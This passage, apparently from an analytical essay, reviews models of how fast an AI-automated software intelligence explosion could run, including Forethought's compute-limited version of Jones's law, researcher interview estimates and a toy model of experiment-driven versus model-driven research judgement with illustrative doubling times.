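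Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) adds experiments to Jones's law by making research input L^α·C^(1−α), where L is cognitive labour and C is the fixed compute for experiments. Each doubling of software then takes

2^(β−λα)

times as long as the last. Fixed compute weakens the feedback, because labour now has the exponent λα instead of λ. The median estimate of r after this adjustment is still 1.2, so doublings get shorter at first. Forethought puts the chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20%. The formula lets enough labour make up for any shortage of compute, an assumption that Forethought itself calls important. Epoch AI warns that software progress may not make experiments much cheaper, in which case a simple model driven by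 labour alone would overstate the case for an explosion.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop in which higher output pays for further research. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if automation advances fast enough.

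*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five researchers from leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, had replaced each employee, while compute grew at its usual rate. The researchers expected progress to be between 2 and 20 times as fast. The scenario has 900 times as much thinking, so if the pace of progress is a power of the amount of thinking, the exponent is between 0.10 and 0.44. Most of the researchers said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run.

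The researchers disagreed about the value of better judgement. Two thought better-designed experiments would speed up the experimental part of a project by 15% or less, and two expected a twofold to fivefold speedup. One researcher argued that many people already choose experiments well, that noise in the data limits how much better anyone could be, and that past experiments are a poor guide to future ones. If that is right, judgement soon reaches a ceiling and its experience curve matters little. Another thought a few experiments provide most of the value, which would make better selection very useful. Claude Opus 5.5's lead over the best experts on TasteVal offers some support for the larger estimates, at least on problems that are easy to score.

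### Judgement from experiments or from new models

Whether progress can accelerate on fixed compute depends partly on where judgement comes from. Suppose AI does all the research at a laboratory whose chips allow 10,000 experiments a year, and the laboratory starts with the experience of 10,000 earlier ones. Let its software efficiency S grow at a yearly rate of

J/S^β

with β = 1, and with judgement J and efficiency S both equal to 1 at the start. If J never changes, S rises by the same amount every year. The first doubling takes a year, and each one after it takes twice as long as the last.

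J could grow with experience, as n^b, where n is the number of experiments so far divided by the initial 10,000. Or it could come with each new model and grow with the software, as S^m. That is how the AI Futures Model works when training compute is fixed. The table gives the months that each doubling of S takes, using invented exponents:

| Judgement | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
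| Constant | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| Grows with experiments, b = 0.32 | 11 | 18 | 30 | 50 |
| Grows with experiments, b = 1.2 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 17 |
| Grows with software, m = 1.2 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Experience helps considerably even at the aircraft exponent of 0.32, since software becomes 16 times as efficient in 9 years instead of 15. But it doesn't make progress accelerate indefinitely. The last two rows have the same exponent and start at almost the same pace, but doublings get longer when judgement depends on experiments and shorter when it depends on the software. In the first case, judgement can grow only as fast as the chips can run experiments. After many years S is proportional to t^((1+b)/β), where t is the time elapsed, so doublings eventually get longer whatever the value of b. In the second, each improvement speeds up the next, and doublings get shorter as long as m is greater than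 β. Even then, the laboratory has to train a new model to benefit, so doublings cannot keep getting shorter unless training runs do too.

Forethought's workarounds change the picture by making experiments cheaper. Suppose the number of experiments a year grows as S^κ, and the rate of progress rises as the power λ of that number. If S grew exponentially, cumulative experiments would grow as S^κ and judgement as S^(κb). Progress therefore accelerates if

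κ(λ + b) > β

when judgement comes from experiments, and if κλ + m > β when it comes from new models. With κ = 1, λ = 0.5 and b = 0.32, the left side of the first condition is 0.82, so progress still slows down.

That calculation may overestimate progress if experiments need less compute but take as long as before. The laboratory can then run more experiments in each round, but not more rounds, so the parallel exponent p replaces b. With p at 0.1, the left side falls to 0.6. If the laboratory instead uses the same efficiency gain to finish each experiment sooner, it can run more rounds. This avoids the duplication that λ represents, so λ becomes 1 and the serial exponent s replaces b. With s at 0.3, the left side is 1.3 and progress accelerates, even though the laboratory runs the same number of experiments on the same chips as in the parallel case.
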